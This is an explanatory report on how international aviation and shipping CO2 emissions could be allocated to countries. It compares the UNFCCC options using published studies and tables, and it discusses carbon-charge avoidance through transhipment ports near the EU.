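The Observatory found a form of avoidance in the eastern Mediterranean that the port list cannot prevent. An ocean-going ship unloads at Port Said and turns back, and a smaller feeder ship takes the containers on to Piraeus in Greece. The large ship owes nothing because it never calls at an EU port, even though Port Said is on the list.

Piraeus's share of long-distance container shipping in the region fell from 34 per cent in 2022–23 to 13 per cent in 2026. The share of long-haul imports that reached the region's EU ports without first changing ships in the region fell from about 68 to 50 per cent between 2023 and 2025. The Red Sea crisis explains at least some of this. In 2025 the Commission thought that the crisis and the war between Israel and Hamas were the main causes of the early changes.

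In the western Mediterranean, the balance between EU and non-EU ports has hardly changed, but some services have moved. Maersk runs a service between the US East Coast, the Middle East and India that used to stop at Algeciras in Spain in both directions. In late 2024 Maersk moved one stop to Tanger Med, and in 2025 it dropped the other. According to the Observatory, the service had generated 33 million euros a year in ETS revenue and now generates none. Under Option 5, Spain's allocation from this service would also have fallen to zero.

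Some freight may also have stopped travelling by sea. The Observatory estimates that ships carrying lorries and trailers took 49.4 per cent of freight between Spain and Italy in 2023 and 44.5 per cent in 2025. However, it had no road data for 2025 and estimated the figure from past trends.

These effects are serious for particular ports but seem modest for the system as a whole. The Observatory calculated that if the Commission listed six more ports, including Felixstowe, London and Southampton, ETS revenue from the ships concerned would rise from 37 million to 355 million euros a year, at 80 euros per allowance. The higher figure represents 4.4 million tonnes of CO2, less than 5 per cent of the 94 million that the ETS covered in 2024 before the phase-in. Some of these ships have good commercial reasons to call at British ports, so deliberate avoidance probably accounts for less than that.

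### Proposals to close the gaps

In July 2026 the Commission proposed to lower the transhipment threshold for listed ports from 65 to 50 per cent and to revise the list every year, according to El Estrecho Digital's *The European Commission reduces the threshold for neighboring transshipment ports to 50%* (2026). The lower threshold would not cover British ports, where transhipment is only about 13 or 14 per cent of traffic. The Commission therefore also wants to include ports within 150 nautical miles of the EU based on their facilities. According to Kuehne+Nagel, a logistics company, these ports would need a draught of more than 11 metres, a berth longer than 250 metres and suitable container cranes.

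The World Shipping Council, which represents container lines, objects that this could penalise ports with no transhipment. The operator of a ship carrying plenty of cargo for Felixstowe would pay the EU for half of the journey from Asia, as if the ship had sailed straight to Rotterdam.

Ports in countries with an equivalent carbon charge would be exempt. The EU and the United Kingdom are negotiating a link between their emissions trading systems, as the European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) notes. If the United Kingdom charged the EU's price for half the emissions from each international voyage, a company would pay for half of the ocean leg whether its ship called first at Felixstowe or Rotterdam, so stopping at Felixstowe would not reduce its carbon charge.

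Route splitting needs a different remedy, because the large ship stays outside the EU. The Observatory proposes a discount for ocean-going ships that still call at EU ports. The scheme would compare *D*, the yearly ETS cost a company could save by splitting a route, with *N*, the yearly cost of the extra port call and of moving the containers between ships. When *D*/*N* is above 1, splitting saves the company money. The discount would grow with the risk of splitting.

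The Commission's proposal includes a discount for containers that change ships in the EU on their way between continents, but only on routes into the EU. In November 2026, European ports, terminal operators and shipping companies jointly asked for the discount to cover outbound voyages and to apply equally at all EU ports (El Estrecho Digital, *Puertos, terminalistas y navieras europeas se unen para reclamar cambios*, 2026). The EU institutions aim to agree on the revised law in the first quarter of 2027.

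## Allocation by where passengers and cargo start and end their journeys

Option 6 allocates emissions by where passengers and cargo start and end their journeys. If a container travels from Singapore to Rotterdam, Singapore and the Netherlands count its share of the emissions, whether the ship sails direct, calls at Felixstowe first or the container is transferred to a feeder ship at Port Said. Under Option 5, which uses the route of the aircraft or ship instead, an extra port call can move emissions from one country to another.

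As under Option 5, the emissions could go to the country at either end or be shared between the two. The examples below use equal shares.

### How Option 7 differs

Option 7, which SBSTA dropped in 1996, assigns emissions to the passenger's country of origin or the cargo owner's country, regardless of the route.

Suppose a British tourist flies to Kenya and back, and the tourist's share of the emissions is 1,600 kg of CO2. Option 6 assigns 800 kg to each country, and Option 7 assigns all 1,600 kg to Britain. If a Kenyan tourist makes the same trip in reverse, Option 6 still assigns 800 kg to each country, but Option 7 assigns all 1,600 kg to Kenya. Option 6 would therefore assign much more than Option 7 to a country with many foreign visitors and few residents who fly.

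"Country of origin" could mean nationality or residence. *National allocation of international aviation and marine CO2-emissions* (Van Velzen and Wit, 2000), the CE Delft study that covered all eight options, defines it as nationality. *Measuring greenhouse gas emissions from international air travel of a country's residents* (Larsson, Kamb and colleagues, 2018) uses residence. The emissions of a Kenyan citizen who lives in London would count toward Kenya's total if the term means nationality and toward Britain's if it means residence.

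If a trading company in Geneva buys oil in Saudi Arabia and ships it to Japan, Option 6 assigns the emissions to Saudi Arabia and Japan, and Option 7 assigns them to Switzerland. If the company sells the oil to a Japanese refinery halfway through the voyage, Option 7 needs a further rule for dividing the emissions between Switzerland and Japan. The sale doesn't change the allocation under Option 6 unless the buyer sends the ship to another country.

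Option 6 has a different problem with cargo, because it may be unclear where the journey ends. The Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee's interim secretariat pointed out in 1994 that sea cargo for a landlocked country always has an intermediate destination in another country. If a Swiss company imports goods through Rotterdam, the ship's records show only that they reached the Netherlands.

### Dividing the fuel among passengers and freight

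Many aircraft carry both passengers and freight, and one fuel figure covers both. A common method splits the fuel between them in proportion to revenue tonne-kilometres (RTK), where one RTK is one tonne of paying passengers or cargo carried one kilometre. This requires a figure for passenger weight.

Van Velzen and Wit used 100 kg per passenger, including baggage. Larsson and colleagues added 60 kg for the seats, toilets and other equipment that an aircraft carries only because it has passengers. ICAO adds 50 kg for every seat, occupied or not, which is about the same per passenger when 80 per cent of seats are occupied.

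The table shows the effect on a flight that burns 60 tonnes of fuel and emits about 189 tonnes of CO2. The aircraft has 300 seats and carries 240 passengers and 16 tonnes of freight.

| Method | Passengers' share of the fuel (%) | CO2 per passenger (kg) | CO2 per tonne of freight (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| By weight, 100 kg per passenger | 60 | 473 | 4,733 |
| By weight, 160 kg per passenger | 71 | 557 | 3,480 |
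| By occupied seat, ignoring freight | 100 | 789 | 0 |

A country that exports flowers by air would prefer the second method, and a country that mainly receives tourists would prefer the first.

In the early 2000s, airlines had no common standard for dividing fuel use between passengers and freight. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Greenhouse gas emissions from international aviation and allocation options*, by the consultant Nielsen, found that some airlines subtracted the fuel used for freight when they reported fuel use per passenger, while others did not. Companies still seem to report emissions from business travel and air freight inconsistently, since Exponential Roadmap's *Harmonised guide on quantifying GHG emissions from flights* (2026) is intended to make their figures comparable.

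Dividing a ship's fuel by cargo weight works well when the ship is full of ore or oil. But a container ship can run out of space before it reaches its weight limit, so using weight alone would assign too little fuel to light, bulky goods.

Ships also make some voyages empty. If Option 6 covered only voyages with cargo, no country would count the 2,520 tonnes of CO2 from the empty return of the tanker that took oil from Saudi Arabia to Japan. If it also assigned the return voyage's emissions to the oil, Saudi Arabia and Japan would count the same amounts as under Option 5 with equal shares.

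### Joining the legs of one journey

Suppose a passenger flies from Britain to Kenya and changes planes in Amsterdam. The passenger's share of the emissions is 100 kg of CO2 on the first leg and 700 kg on the second.

| Kilograms of CO2 | Britain | Netherlands | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each leg split equally | 50 | 400 | 350 |
| Whole journey split equally | 400 | 0 | 400 |

If a passenger changes planes in the Netherlands and each leg is treated as a separate journey, the Netherlands counts half the emissions from each leg, even though the passenger may never leave the airport. That is more than either the origin or the destination country counts. Treating both legs as one journey leaves the Netherlands with none of these emissions.

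A common criticism of Option 6, made in the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's report, is that it disadvantages countries with large hub airports, as Options 3 and 5 do. This is true only if the legs of a connecting journey are counted separately. Van Velzen and Wit, whose results the report used, counted them separately. They assigned half of each flight's RTKs to the country at each end, then multiplied by the world average of CO2 per RTK. Their version of Option 6 is therefore closer to Option 5 than the definition requires.

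Joining the legs also gives a more sensible result when an airline opens a direct route. Suppose a direct flight from Britain to Kenya emits 750 kg per passenger, 50 kg less than the journey through Amsterdam. With the legs joined, Britain's share falls from 400 to 375 kg. Option 3 counts fuel loaded at a country's airports. If each aircraft loads the fuel for its next leg, Britain's figure under that option would rise from 100 to 750 kg, even though the journey emits less. Larsson and colleagues make the same criticism of counting by fuel sales.

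Governments would still need to define a single journey. If the passenger spends three days in Amsterdam, or buys a separate ticket for each flight, the two flights less obviously belong together. A time limit on stopovers could settle most cases. With a 24-hour limit, for example, the three-day visit would split the trip into two journeys, and the Netherlands would again count 400 kg.

An airline knows the full route if the passenger books it on one ticket, but governments do not routinely receive this information. In 1996 the UNFCCC secretariat wrote that there was no system for collecting the data and no method for calculating the emissions. According to Nielsen's report, airlines may have statistics on where passengers and freight come from but rarely publish them, and disclosing them might raise legal or competition problems.

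### Air travel by people who live in Sweden

Larsson and colleagues estimated the emissions from international flights by Sweden's residents between 1990 and 2014. They applied Option 7, but they had to solve one of the main problems of Option 6, which is following passengers beyond the first airport abroad.

The calculation multiplies three numbers:

- **Trips.** The researchers started from official counts of international passengers at Swedish airports and used passenger surveys to exclude foreign residents. They added Swedish residents who flew from Copenhagen and Oslo.
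- **Distance.** A telephone survey of 20,000 people a year asked about recent trips. Over the five years they used, it recorded 9,207 international air trips, with the airport of departure and the final destination.
- **Emissions per passenger-kilometre.** They divided the world's civil aviation emissions between passengers and freight by weight, then divided the passengers' part by the distance that all passengers flew.

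In 2014, Swedish residents made an average of one international round trip each, of about 5,800 km. At 100 grams of CO2 per passenger-kilometre, that is 580 kg per person, or about 5.6 million tonnes for the country, up from 3.5 million tonnes in 1990.

The study's headline figure for 2014 is 11 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent, about the same as the emissions from car traffic in Sweden. The researchers multiplied the CO2 emissions by 1.9 to include other warming effects of flying, such as those of nitrogen oxides and condensation trails. The size of these effects is uncertain, so the CO2 figure is better for comparison with the other options.

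Counting by residence gives Sweden far more emissions than counting by fuel sales. In the UNFCCC secretariat's figures, aviation fuel delivered in Sweden in 1992 produced only 1.0 million tonnes of CO2. Counting by fuel sales leaves out flights home to Sweden and any travel after the first stop abroad. Internationales Verkehrswesen's *Swedish researchers encourage people to fly less* quotes Larsson's example of a trip from Stockholm to New York via Amsterdam, for which this method would count only the fuel loaded in Stockholm.

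Option 6 would probably assign Sweden slightly lower emissions than Option 7. In 2014, about 55 per cent of international passengers at Stockholm's main airport lived in Sweden. If residents and visitors flew equally far and nobody changed planes, Option 7 would assign Sweden 55 per cent of these passengers' emissions, while Option 6 would assign it half.

The estimate uses the shortest distance between the first airport and the final destination, so it leaves out the detour through a transfer airport. Survey respondents may also forget trips, although the researchers used the survey only for distances and took the number of trips from airport statistics. They consider the result reliable enough to inform national decision-makers. A figure used to decide whether Sweden had met a legal target would probably need to be more reliable.

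*Climate footprint from Swedish residents' air travel*, a follow-up by Kamb and Larsson, found that international trips accounted for 93 per cent of the emissions from Swedish residents' flights. It put the total at about 1.1 tonnes of CO2 equivalent per person a year, around five times the world average.

### Shipping emissions assigned through trade data

For cargo, researchers can start from customs statistics, which record what one country sells to another. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Trade-linked shipping CO2 emissions*, used this approach for the world's international shipping in 2018:

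1. They took the weight of goods traded between each pair of countries, divided into more than 1,200 types of commodity.
2. They estimated how much of each flow went by sea.
3. They matched the goods to types of ship and calculated the distance along real shipping routes.
4. They multiplied the weight by the distance and by the ship's emissions per tonne carried one nautical mile.

The last figure came from ship-tracking data on about 790,000 international voyages. For bulk carriers it was 7.7 grams of CO2 per tonne-nautical mile, so shipping 100,000 tonnes of ore 11,000 nautical miles would produce about 8,470 tonnes of CO2. If the exporting and importing countries split this equally, each would count 4,235 tonnes.

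The method gave a total of 746 million tonnes of CO2. The researchers' separate calculation from ship tracking alone gave 727 million, and IMO's estimate for international voyages that year was 740 million. The totals agree well, but this does not show that any one country's share is right.

The next table gives four of the largest flows.

| Trade flow, 2018 | Share of shipping CO2 (%) | Share of seaborne trade by weight (%) | Share of seaborne trade by value (%) |
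|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil to China | 5.42 | 3.30 | 0.74 |
| Australia to China | 3.38 | 7.73 | 1.23 |
| China to United States | 1.59 | 0.54 | 4.04 |
| China to Germany | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.83 |

Shipping Brazil's exports to China produced about 40 million tonnes of CO2, so Option 6 with equal shares would assign about 20 million to each country for this flow alone. Australia sent China more than twice the weight but is much closer. Shipping between China and the United States, in both directions, produced about 22 million tonnes. This is close to the 23 million that an earlier study from the same university found, according to Caixin Global's *Tsinghua University Team Maps Pollution Footprint of Global Shipping Trade* (2019).

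Singapore and Spain, where many containers change ships, have much higher emissions when Wang and colleagues count by voyage than when they count by trade, which follows the cargo instead of the ship. Counted by trade, both countries' emissions are similar to those of Italy and Canada.

Choices within the method can matter just as much. For Brazil's exports in 2014, Wang and colleagues calculated 59 million tonnes of CO2, while an earlier study based on Brazilian shipping manifests had found 26 million. They say the figures differ mainly because the earlier study used the cargo's first port of arrival instead of the country that finally imported it, and left out the ships' empty voyages. Governments would have to agree on both points before they could use such figures.

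Landlocked countries also remain a problem. Wang and colleagues treated 49 countries and territories individually and grouped the rest, including Switzerland and Austria, as "others".

The second step, estimating the share of trade that goes by sea, is another weak point. Where Wang and colleagues had no data for a pair of countries, they used rough factors, such as 0.3 for trade within Europe, where much freight goes by road and rail. If the model assumes that 30 per cent of a flow goes by sea but the true share is 50 per cent, it misses two-fifths of the flow's shipping emissions.

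Luo (2026), in *Global mapping of disaggregated international trade-linked transportation CO2 emissions*, tries to improve this step by using machine learning to estimate how each commodity travels between each pair of countries. Luo found that simplified shares for each type of transport can significantly bias the emissions a model assigns to individual countries. Luo also found that international trade caused 971 million tonnes of transport emissions in 2021. This total covers more than shipping, so it does not show that shipping emissions rose after 2018.

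### Does the allocation follow the benefit?

The main argument for allocating emissions by where passengers and cargo start and end their journeys is that emissions should go to the countries that benefit from the journey. Larsson and colleagues make this argument for Option 7, on the grounds that the passenger gains most from a flight. It also favours Option 6 over the options that assign emissions to the country of a transfer airport or refuelling port, which the passenger or cargo only passes through.

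It is less clear that the countries at the two ends of a journey benefit equally. When a British tourist visits Kenya, the tourist gets the holiday and Kenyan hotels get the income, and there is no obvious way to compare the two. Kenya could object to counting half the flight's emissions when few of its residents can afford to fly. Nielsen's report gives average air travel of about 1,200 km a year for Europeans and 3,400 km for Americans, but generally less than 100 km for people in developing countries.

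Under Option 6, a country's share of cargo emissions depends more on the weight of its cargo and the distance it travels than on its value. Brazil's exports to China produce over 5 per cent of shipping emissions but make up less than 1 per cent of seaborne trade by value. Countries other than the two trading partners also benefit from the trade, including those where the shipping company and the cargo's owner are based. Wang and colleagues warn that making trading partners responsible for shipping emissions could be unfair.

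Option 6 also treats the importing country as the end of the journey, even if the goods are later exported again. Suppose Japan ships components to China, where a factory puts them into phones for the United States. Option 6 treats this as two journeys, so China counts half the emissions from each. To assign all of these emissions to the United States, governments would need full consumption-based accounting, which Larsson and colleagues considered as a ninth option for air travel. In their example, the emissions from a Volvo employee's business trip would go to the countries where people buy Volvo cars. They rejected this option because the data for individual products such as airline tickets are much less reliable.

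### What a government could do about its share

Better data would not give a government control over the companies that carry its passengers and cargo. If a Dutch airline flies a passenger from Britain to Kenya, Britain and Kenya count the emissions, but neither is the airline's home state. The interim secretariat thought in 1994 that governments might have even fewer effective policies under this option than under other options, because the allocation does not directly concern the aircraft or ship. Governments could tax the passengers or goods, but taxes on goods would have to comply with trade agreements.

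Several European countries tax airline tickets. Larsson and colleagues cite evidence that the UK's tax, introduced in 1994, reduced demand for flights. However, a tax that is the same for every aircraft gives airlines no reason to use more efficient ones.

Passengers could also avoid a ticket tax by starting their journey elsewhere. Someone who lives in Malmö can easily cross the bridge to Copenhagen and fly from there. If the journey is counted from the airport, Option 6 would assign half of that passenger's flight emissions to Denmark instead of Sweden. Option 7 would still assign them to Sweden, which is one reason Larsson and colleagues see no risk that a country could lower its figure while raising global emissions.

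Using world averages weakens the incentive further. Swedish residents' international trips make up about 1 per cent of the distance the world's airline passengers fly. Suppose Sweden persuaded airlines to cut emissions on those trips by 10 per cent. That would save about 560,000 tonnes of CO2, but the world average would fall by only about 0.1 per cent, so Sweden's figure would fall by roughly 5,000 tonnes. To credit Sweden with the full saving, statisticians would need fuel data for the flights its residents took.

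*Mitigation of CO2 emissions from international shipping through national allocation* (Selin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) concludes that a version of Option 4, assigning shipping emissions to the countries of ship owners under the UNFCCC, best meets its criteria of effectiveness and equity. An owner can order a more efficient ship, but a country that imports a few containers on it has little say in how it is built or run.

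## What each option would assign to particular countries

The Dutch Civil Aviation Authority commissioned van Velzen and Wit to calculate how many tonnes each option would add to the national totals of 23 countries. Their study, published in 2000, still seems to be the fullest comparison for aviation, because it covers all eight options. For shipping, it covers only the first three.

The 23 countries are the 15 states then in the European Union, plus Switzerland, Norway, the United States, Canada, Brazil, Japan, Australia and the former Soviet Union, which the study treats as one country. All except Brazil had the stricter duties of Annex I Parties.

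### Aviation emissions in 23 countries

Van Velzen and Wit used a computer model called AERO, which covered the world's flights in 1992 between more than 50,000 pairs of cities. The model sorted aircraft into nine types, each with an older and a newer version, and estimated the fuel used on every flight. In the model, international flights emitted 243.2 million tonnes of CO2, or about 62 per cent of the emissions from all flights, and the study divides this amount among countries.

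The national emissions figures are from 1990 because no single year had all the data. The mismatch in years probably matters little, since fuel sales to international aviation rose by less than 1 per cent between 1990 and 1992, according to UN statistics.

The table gives the results for seven countries. Option 1 assigns nothing to any of them.

| Million tonnes of CO2 | United Kingdom | Spain | Netherlands | Switzerland | Japan | United States | Former Soviet Union | All countries outside the 23 |
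|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 2: national emissions | 6.68 | 2.59 | 1.92 | 0.52 | 12.87 | 56.78 | 36.34 | 87.45 |
| Option 3: fuel sale | 16.57 | 6.63 | 5.24 | 3.52 | 18.29 | 44.24 | 1.83 | 88.13 |
| Option 4: airline | 20.50 | 4.57 | 7.35 | 4.51 | 15.75 | 52.91 | 3.83 | 71.91 |
| Option 5: route of aircraft | 16.54 | 6.61 | 5.25 | 3.54 | 18.32 | 44.50 | 2.05 | 87.60 |
| Option 6: route of passengers and cargo | 17.80 | 6.81 | 5.90 | 3.55 | 17.50 | 45.77 | 1.84 | 87.59 |
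| Option 7: origin of passengers, owner of cargo | 10.88 | 5.77 | 3.29 | 2.63 | 36.96 | 62.65 | 6.24 | 42.96 |
| Option 8: national airspace | 3.72 | 2.31 | 0.92 | 1.25 | 2.58 | 11.25 | 7.57 | 47.74 |

The former Soviet Union's share varies most across the options. It produced about 15 per cent of the world's national emissions, so Option 2 assigns it about 15 per cent of international aviation emissions, although its departing flights burned less than 1 per cent of the fuel. Nuclear power kept France's national emissions low, so France would count 4.33 million tonnes under Option 2, compared with 10.03 million if emissions were assigned by fuel sales.

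Allocating emissions by airline instead of by fuel sale assigns less to holiday destinations. Spain's figure is about 30 per cent lower and Greece's about 40 per cent lower, because foreign charter airlines brought many of their tourists. The Netherlands and the United Kingdom, which have large airlines, would be assigned more.

A small allocation can add a large percentage to a country's emissions. Allocation by where fuel is sold would assign Switzerland 3.52 million tonnes, adding 7.8 per cent to its national total, and the United States 44.24 million tonnes, adding 0.9 per cent. Allocation by airline would add 10 per cent to Switzerland's total.

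Van Velzen and Wit also projected the results to 2010, when they expected international flights to emit 424 million tonnes. Japan's allocation by fuel sale would double to 38 million tonnes. Switzerland's would rise to 13.9 per cent of its national emissions, partly because the projection assumes that countries reduce their national emissions to meet their Kyoto targets. Under every option, the 23 countries' combined share of international aviation would fall, because traffic was growing faster elsewhere, particularly in Asia.

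The options also differ in how much they assign to countries without targets. Options 3, 5 and 6 would assign about 36 per cent of the emissions to countries outside the 23, compared with 30 per cent for allocation by airline and 18 per cent under Option 7. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency used these differences to argue that Option 4 might be fairer to developing countries, since much of the fuel sold there probably goes to flights for people who live in Annex I countries. The agency's 2003 report reprinted van Velzen and Wit's percentages, though it has sometimes been taken for a second calculation.

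### Results that follow from the method

Options 3 and 5 give almost the same figures in the table, largely because Van Velzen and Wit had no data on tankering and assumed that every aircraft buys exactly the fuel it needs at the airport it leaves. Under that assumption, Option 3 assigns each country the emissions from flights departing its airports.

With equal shares, Option 5 assigns a country the average of the emissions from its departing and arriving flights. For the United Kingdom, departures produced 16.57 million tonnes and the average is 16.54 million, so arrivals must have produced about 16.51 million. Departures and arrivals produced similar amounts because most aircraft return by the same route. The study therefore cannot be used to estimate how much a country with cheap fuel would gain or lose if governments chose Option 5 instead of Option 3, which is one of the main practical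 differences between the options.

For Option 4, the researchers lacked reliable figures for each airline's fuel use, so they divided the emissions in proportion to revenue tonne-kilometres. This method assigns an airline with old, half-empty aircraft the same emissions per tonne-kilometre as one with new, full aircraft. The ICAO secretariat also warned that its data on airlines might be incomplete. Luxembourg's figure under this option, 0.07 million tonnes, looks much too low for a country that was already home to Cargolux, a large freight airline.

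The study's version of Option 6 treats each flight leg separately, so a hub country counts emissions from passengers who only change planes there. The Netherlands would count 5.90 million tonnes, more than under Option 5. If a third of the Dutch tonne-kilometres came from passengers and freight transferring there between two other countries, treating each of those journeys as a whole would lower the Dutch figure to about 3.9 million tonnes.

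The remaining differences between Options 5 and 6 come from how efficient and how full the aircraft are. Option 6 applies the world's average emissions per tonne-kilometre, so a country served by inefficient aircraft is assigned less than under Option 5. In the table, the former Soviet Union is assigned 1.84 million tonnes under Option 6 and 2.05 million under Option 5. The study's text reverses these two results.

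For Option 7, Van Velzen and Wit found no usable data on passengers or cargo owners, so they divided emissions among countries in proportion to gross national product (GNP), a measure of national income. They called this assumption crude. Japan receives 15 per cent of the world's international aviation emissions because it had 15 per cent of the world's income, regardless of how often its residents flew abroad. For the same reason, Italy receives 12.50 million tonnes, compared with 4.67 million when emissions are allocated by fuel sale.

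Larsson and colleagues used passenger counts and travel surveys to estimate that Swedish residents' international flights emitted 3.5 million tonnes of CO2 in 1990. The GNP method gives Sweden 2.48 million. This comparison is only a rough check because the two studies also estimated emissions differently, so national income may not be the only reason for the gap.

Under Option 8, 127.86 million tonnes, or 52.6 per cent of the total, remain unassigned. (The study's text gives 53.06 per cent, which does not match its table.) The researchers counted airspace above land but not above territorial waters. The option is least favourable to large countries under busy routes. Canada would be assigned 9.77 million tonnes, compared with 6.09 million by fuel sale. Japan's figure would fall from 18.29 million to 2.58 million because most flights to and from Japan are soon over the sea.

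### How much aviation there was to divide

All these results depend on the total of 243 million tonnes, which is very uncertain. Fuel statistics that van Velzen and Wit collected for 1990 imply 273 million tonnes, and in 1996 the UNFCCC secretariat estimated about 435 million for 1990.

The secretariat's figure probably includes many domestic flights, since it is higher than the model's 394 million tonnes for all flights in 1992. Olivier and Peters (1999), in *International marine and aviation bunker fuel*, found the same problem in data from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which gave the United States 43 per cent of the aviation fuel recorded as international worldwide in 1990. They thought that a substantial part of the US fuel was used for domestic flights. In the statistics that van Velzen and Wit collected, the US share was only 7 per cent.

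Aviation's apparent growth rate depends on the starting estimate. The 597 million tonnes that ICAO reported for 2024 is 1.37 times the secretariat's estimate but about 2.5 times the model's.

The combined total for Van Velzen and Wit's 23 countries was 155 million tonnes in the model and 153 million in the fuel statistics. The totals are close because large errors happen to cancel out, as the next table shows. Van Velzen and Wit, however, thought the match might mean that the figure was fairly reliable.

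| International aviation, million tonnes of CO2 | Flight model, 1992 | Fuel statistics, 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Former Soviet Union | 1.8 | 41.1 |
| United States | 44.2 | 19.5 |
| United Kingdom | 16.6 | 12.9 |
| Spain | 6.6 | 3.5 |
| The other 19 countries | 85.8 | 76.0 |
| All 23 countries | 155.1 | 153.0 |
| Rest of the world | 88.1 | 120.2 |
| World | 243.2 | 273.2 |

For the 21 countries other than the former Soviet Union and the United States, the model's total is 18 per cent higher than the total in the statistics.

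Some differences between the model and the fuel statistics are large enough to reverse the order of the options. In the model, the former Soviet Union would count far more under Option 2 than by fuel sale. With the fuel statistics, it would count 41.1 million tonnes by fuel sale, more than its 36.34 million under Option 2. The statistics are probably wrong, since the secretariat's estimate from flight schedules gave Russia only 5.4 million tonnes in 1993.

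Later evidence supports the model's aviation figure for the United Kingdom, 16.57 million tonnes. Adding the study's 7.73 million from marine fuel gives 24.3 million, close to the total of about 24 million that the British government's recent figures imply for the two sectors around 1990, counted by fuel sales. With the aviation figure from the old statistics, the sum would be only 20.6 million.

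Faber, Boon and colleagues (2006), in *Aviation and maritime transport in a post 2012 climate policy regime*, compared two estimates of international aviation emissions in 2000. A model based on airline timetables gave 266 million tonnes, and the IEA's fuel sales gave 358 million. The timetables left out charter flights and the model ignored detours and wind, while the fuel sales included military aircraft. The researchers preferred the fuel sales and scaled the model's results up to match them, which multiplied the former Soviet Union's emissions by six but raised those of the United States by about 25 per cent.

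Even within the European Union, estimates for individual countries differed between sources. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency lists Spain's international aviation emissions as 10.4 million tonnes of CO2 in Eurostat's flight-based data, but 7.7 million in both Spain's report to the UNFCCC and the IEA's statistics. For Germany, the Eurostat, UNFCCC and IEA figures are 17.3, 16.7 and 20.4 million tonnes.

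Some of this comes from how countries separate domestic from international flights. According to the Danish Environmental Protection Agency, Eurostat's figure for Portugal's international flight emissions was about 2.4 times what Portugal had reported to the UNFCCC. For domestic and international flights together, Eurostat's figure was only 20 per cent higher. Portugal had apparently counted as domestic much of what Eurostat counted as international.

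### Shipping: the Netherlands under Options 2 and 3

The choice of option matters even more for marine fuel, because a few ports sell so much of it. Van Velzen and Wit divided 366 million tonnes of CO2 from international shipping in 1990 among countries; the secretariat's estimate was 441 million. Their Option 3 figures come from fuel statistics, so they reflect where ships bought their fuel, unlike the aviation results.

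| International shipping, 1990 | Option 2: national emissions (million tonnes of CO2) | Option 3: fuel sale (million tonnes of CO2) | Option 3 as a share of national emissions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 2.89 | 33.19 | 19.8 |
| Belgium | 2.00 | 12.52 | 10.8 |
| Greece | 1.46 | 7.70 | 9.1 |
| Germany | 17.47 | 7.51 | 0.7 |
| Switzerland | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| United States | 85.45 | 88.08 | 1.8 |
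| Former Soviet Union | 54.69 | 5.97 | 0.2 |

For shipping alone, Option 2 would add 1.7 per cent to every country's total. Option 3, which allocates emissions by fuel sales, would assign the Netherlands more than 11 times as much as Option 2. With aviation included, Option 3 would raise the Dutch national total by about 23 per cent and Option 2 by about 3 per cent. Germany, by contrast, would be assigned more than twice as much under Option 2 as under Option 3.

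The United States seems to have little reason to prefer either option, but its figure for fuel sales is doubtful. Olivier and Peters found that recorded American sales of marine fuel rose by 52 per cent between 1989 and 1990, which they treated as a break in the data. If 1989 had been the base year, the United States would have been assigned about 58 million tonnes under Option 3, well below its figure under Option 2.

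### Shipping by flag, owner and operator

Van Velzen and Wit did not calculate Option 4 for ships. Heitmann and Khalilian (2010), in *Accounting for CO2 Emissions from International Shipping*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2011, did so for 2007, with separate results for the country of the flag, the owner and the operator. For each country they calculated

*E* = Σ *q*<sub>j</sub> × *c*<sub>j</sub> × *ε*<sub>j</sub>

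Here *q*<sub>j</sub> is the number of the country's ships of a given type and size, *c*<sub>j</sub> is the average amount of fuel such a ship burns in a year, and *ε*<sub>j</sub> is the CO2 from a tonne of that fuel. Suppose a country has ten container ships of a size that burns 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year. At 3.13 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of fuel, the country counts 626,000 tonnes of CO2 for those ships.

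The formula gives the same result whether those ten ships crossed the Pacific all year or spent half of it at anchor. Heitmann and Khalilian had no data on ship movements, but they argued that nearly all ships were in use in 2007 because trade was so strong.

Allocation by owner assigned the most emissions to Germany, Japan and Greece, followed by China and the United States. Allocation by operator assigned the most to Japan, Greece and China, followed by Denmark and the United States. Allocation by flag would have assigned much of the total to countries such as Panama and Liberia. About three quarters of the merchant fleet's carrying capacity was registered in countries with no binding Kyoto Protocol target.

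Ship tracking has since made it unnecessary to assume equal activity. Boston University's *Emissions Freight* summarises a 2021 study that followed individual ships through 2015 and compared five allocation rules. The table shows what each rule would assign to seven countries.

| Million tonnes of CO2, 2015 | Fuel sale | Flag | Owner | Operator | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 141 | 47 | 25 | 39 | 53 |
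| Panama | 12 | 119 | Not in top 20 | Not in top 20 | Not in top 20 |
| Netherlands | 45 | 11 | 11 | 14 | 15 |
| Greece | 6 | 18 | 79 | 60 | 81 |
| Germany | 8 | 8 | 67 | 48 | 67 |
| Japan | 14 | 9 | 84 | 68 | 65 |
| China | 57 | 61 | 63 | 55 | 59 |

China's allocation is between 55 and 63 million tonnes under every rule, so it has little to gain from preferring one. Greece's highest figure is more than 13 times its lowest. The 27 countries now in the European Union would together be allocated 132 million tonnes by fuel sale and 230 million by owner.

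The two studies seem to disagree about how concentrated the emissions are. Heitmann and Khalilian found that the three versions of Option 4 would assign about half of the total to the top ten countries, while the 2021 study puts their share at 69 to 75 per cent under every rule. The difference may arise because the ships that Heitmann and Khalilian could link to a country burned only a little over 70 per cent of the world fleet's fuel. Half of the total is about 70 per cent of those ships' share, which is within the 2021 study's range.

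### Fuel sales and ship activity

Researchers have also disagreed about shipping's total emissions. Some add up fuel sales, and others estimate fuel use from ships' engines and activity. The table gives both kinds of estimate for international shipping. The figures for 2001 are from Faber and colleagues, for 2007 from Heitmann and Khalilian, and for 2015 from the 2021 study.

| Year | From fuel sales (million tonnes of CO2) | From ship activity (million tonnes of CO2) |
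|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 442 | 813 to 913 |
| 2007 | 610 | 870 |
| 2015 | 662 | 690 |

Faber and colleagues trusted fuel sales more than estimates from ship activity, because the activity estimates required many assumptions and included some coastal shipping. But IMO's 2009 greenhouse gas study, the source of Heitmann and Khalilian's activity figures, considered the sales statistics less reliable. By 2015 the two methods differed by only about 4 per cent. Ship tracking probably helped, since it let researchers exclude ships that stayed almost entirely in one country's waters.

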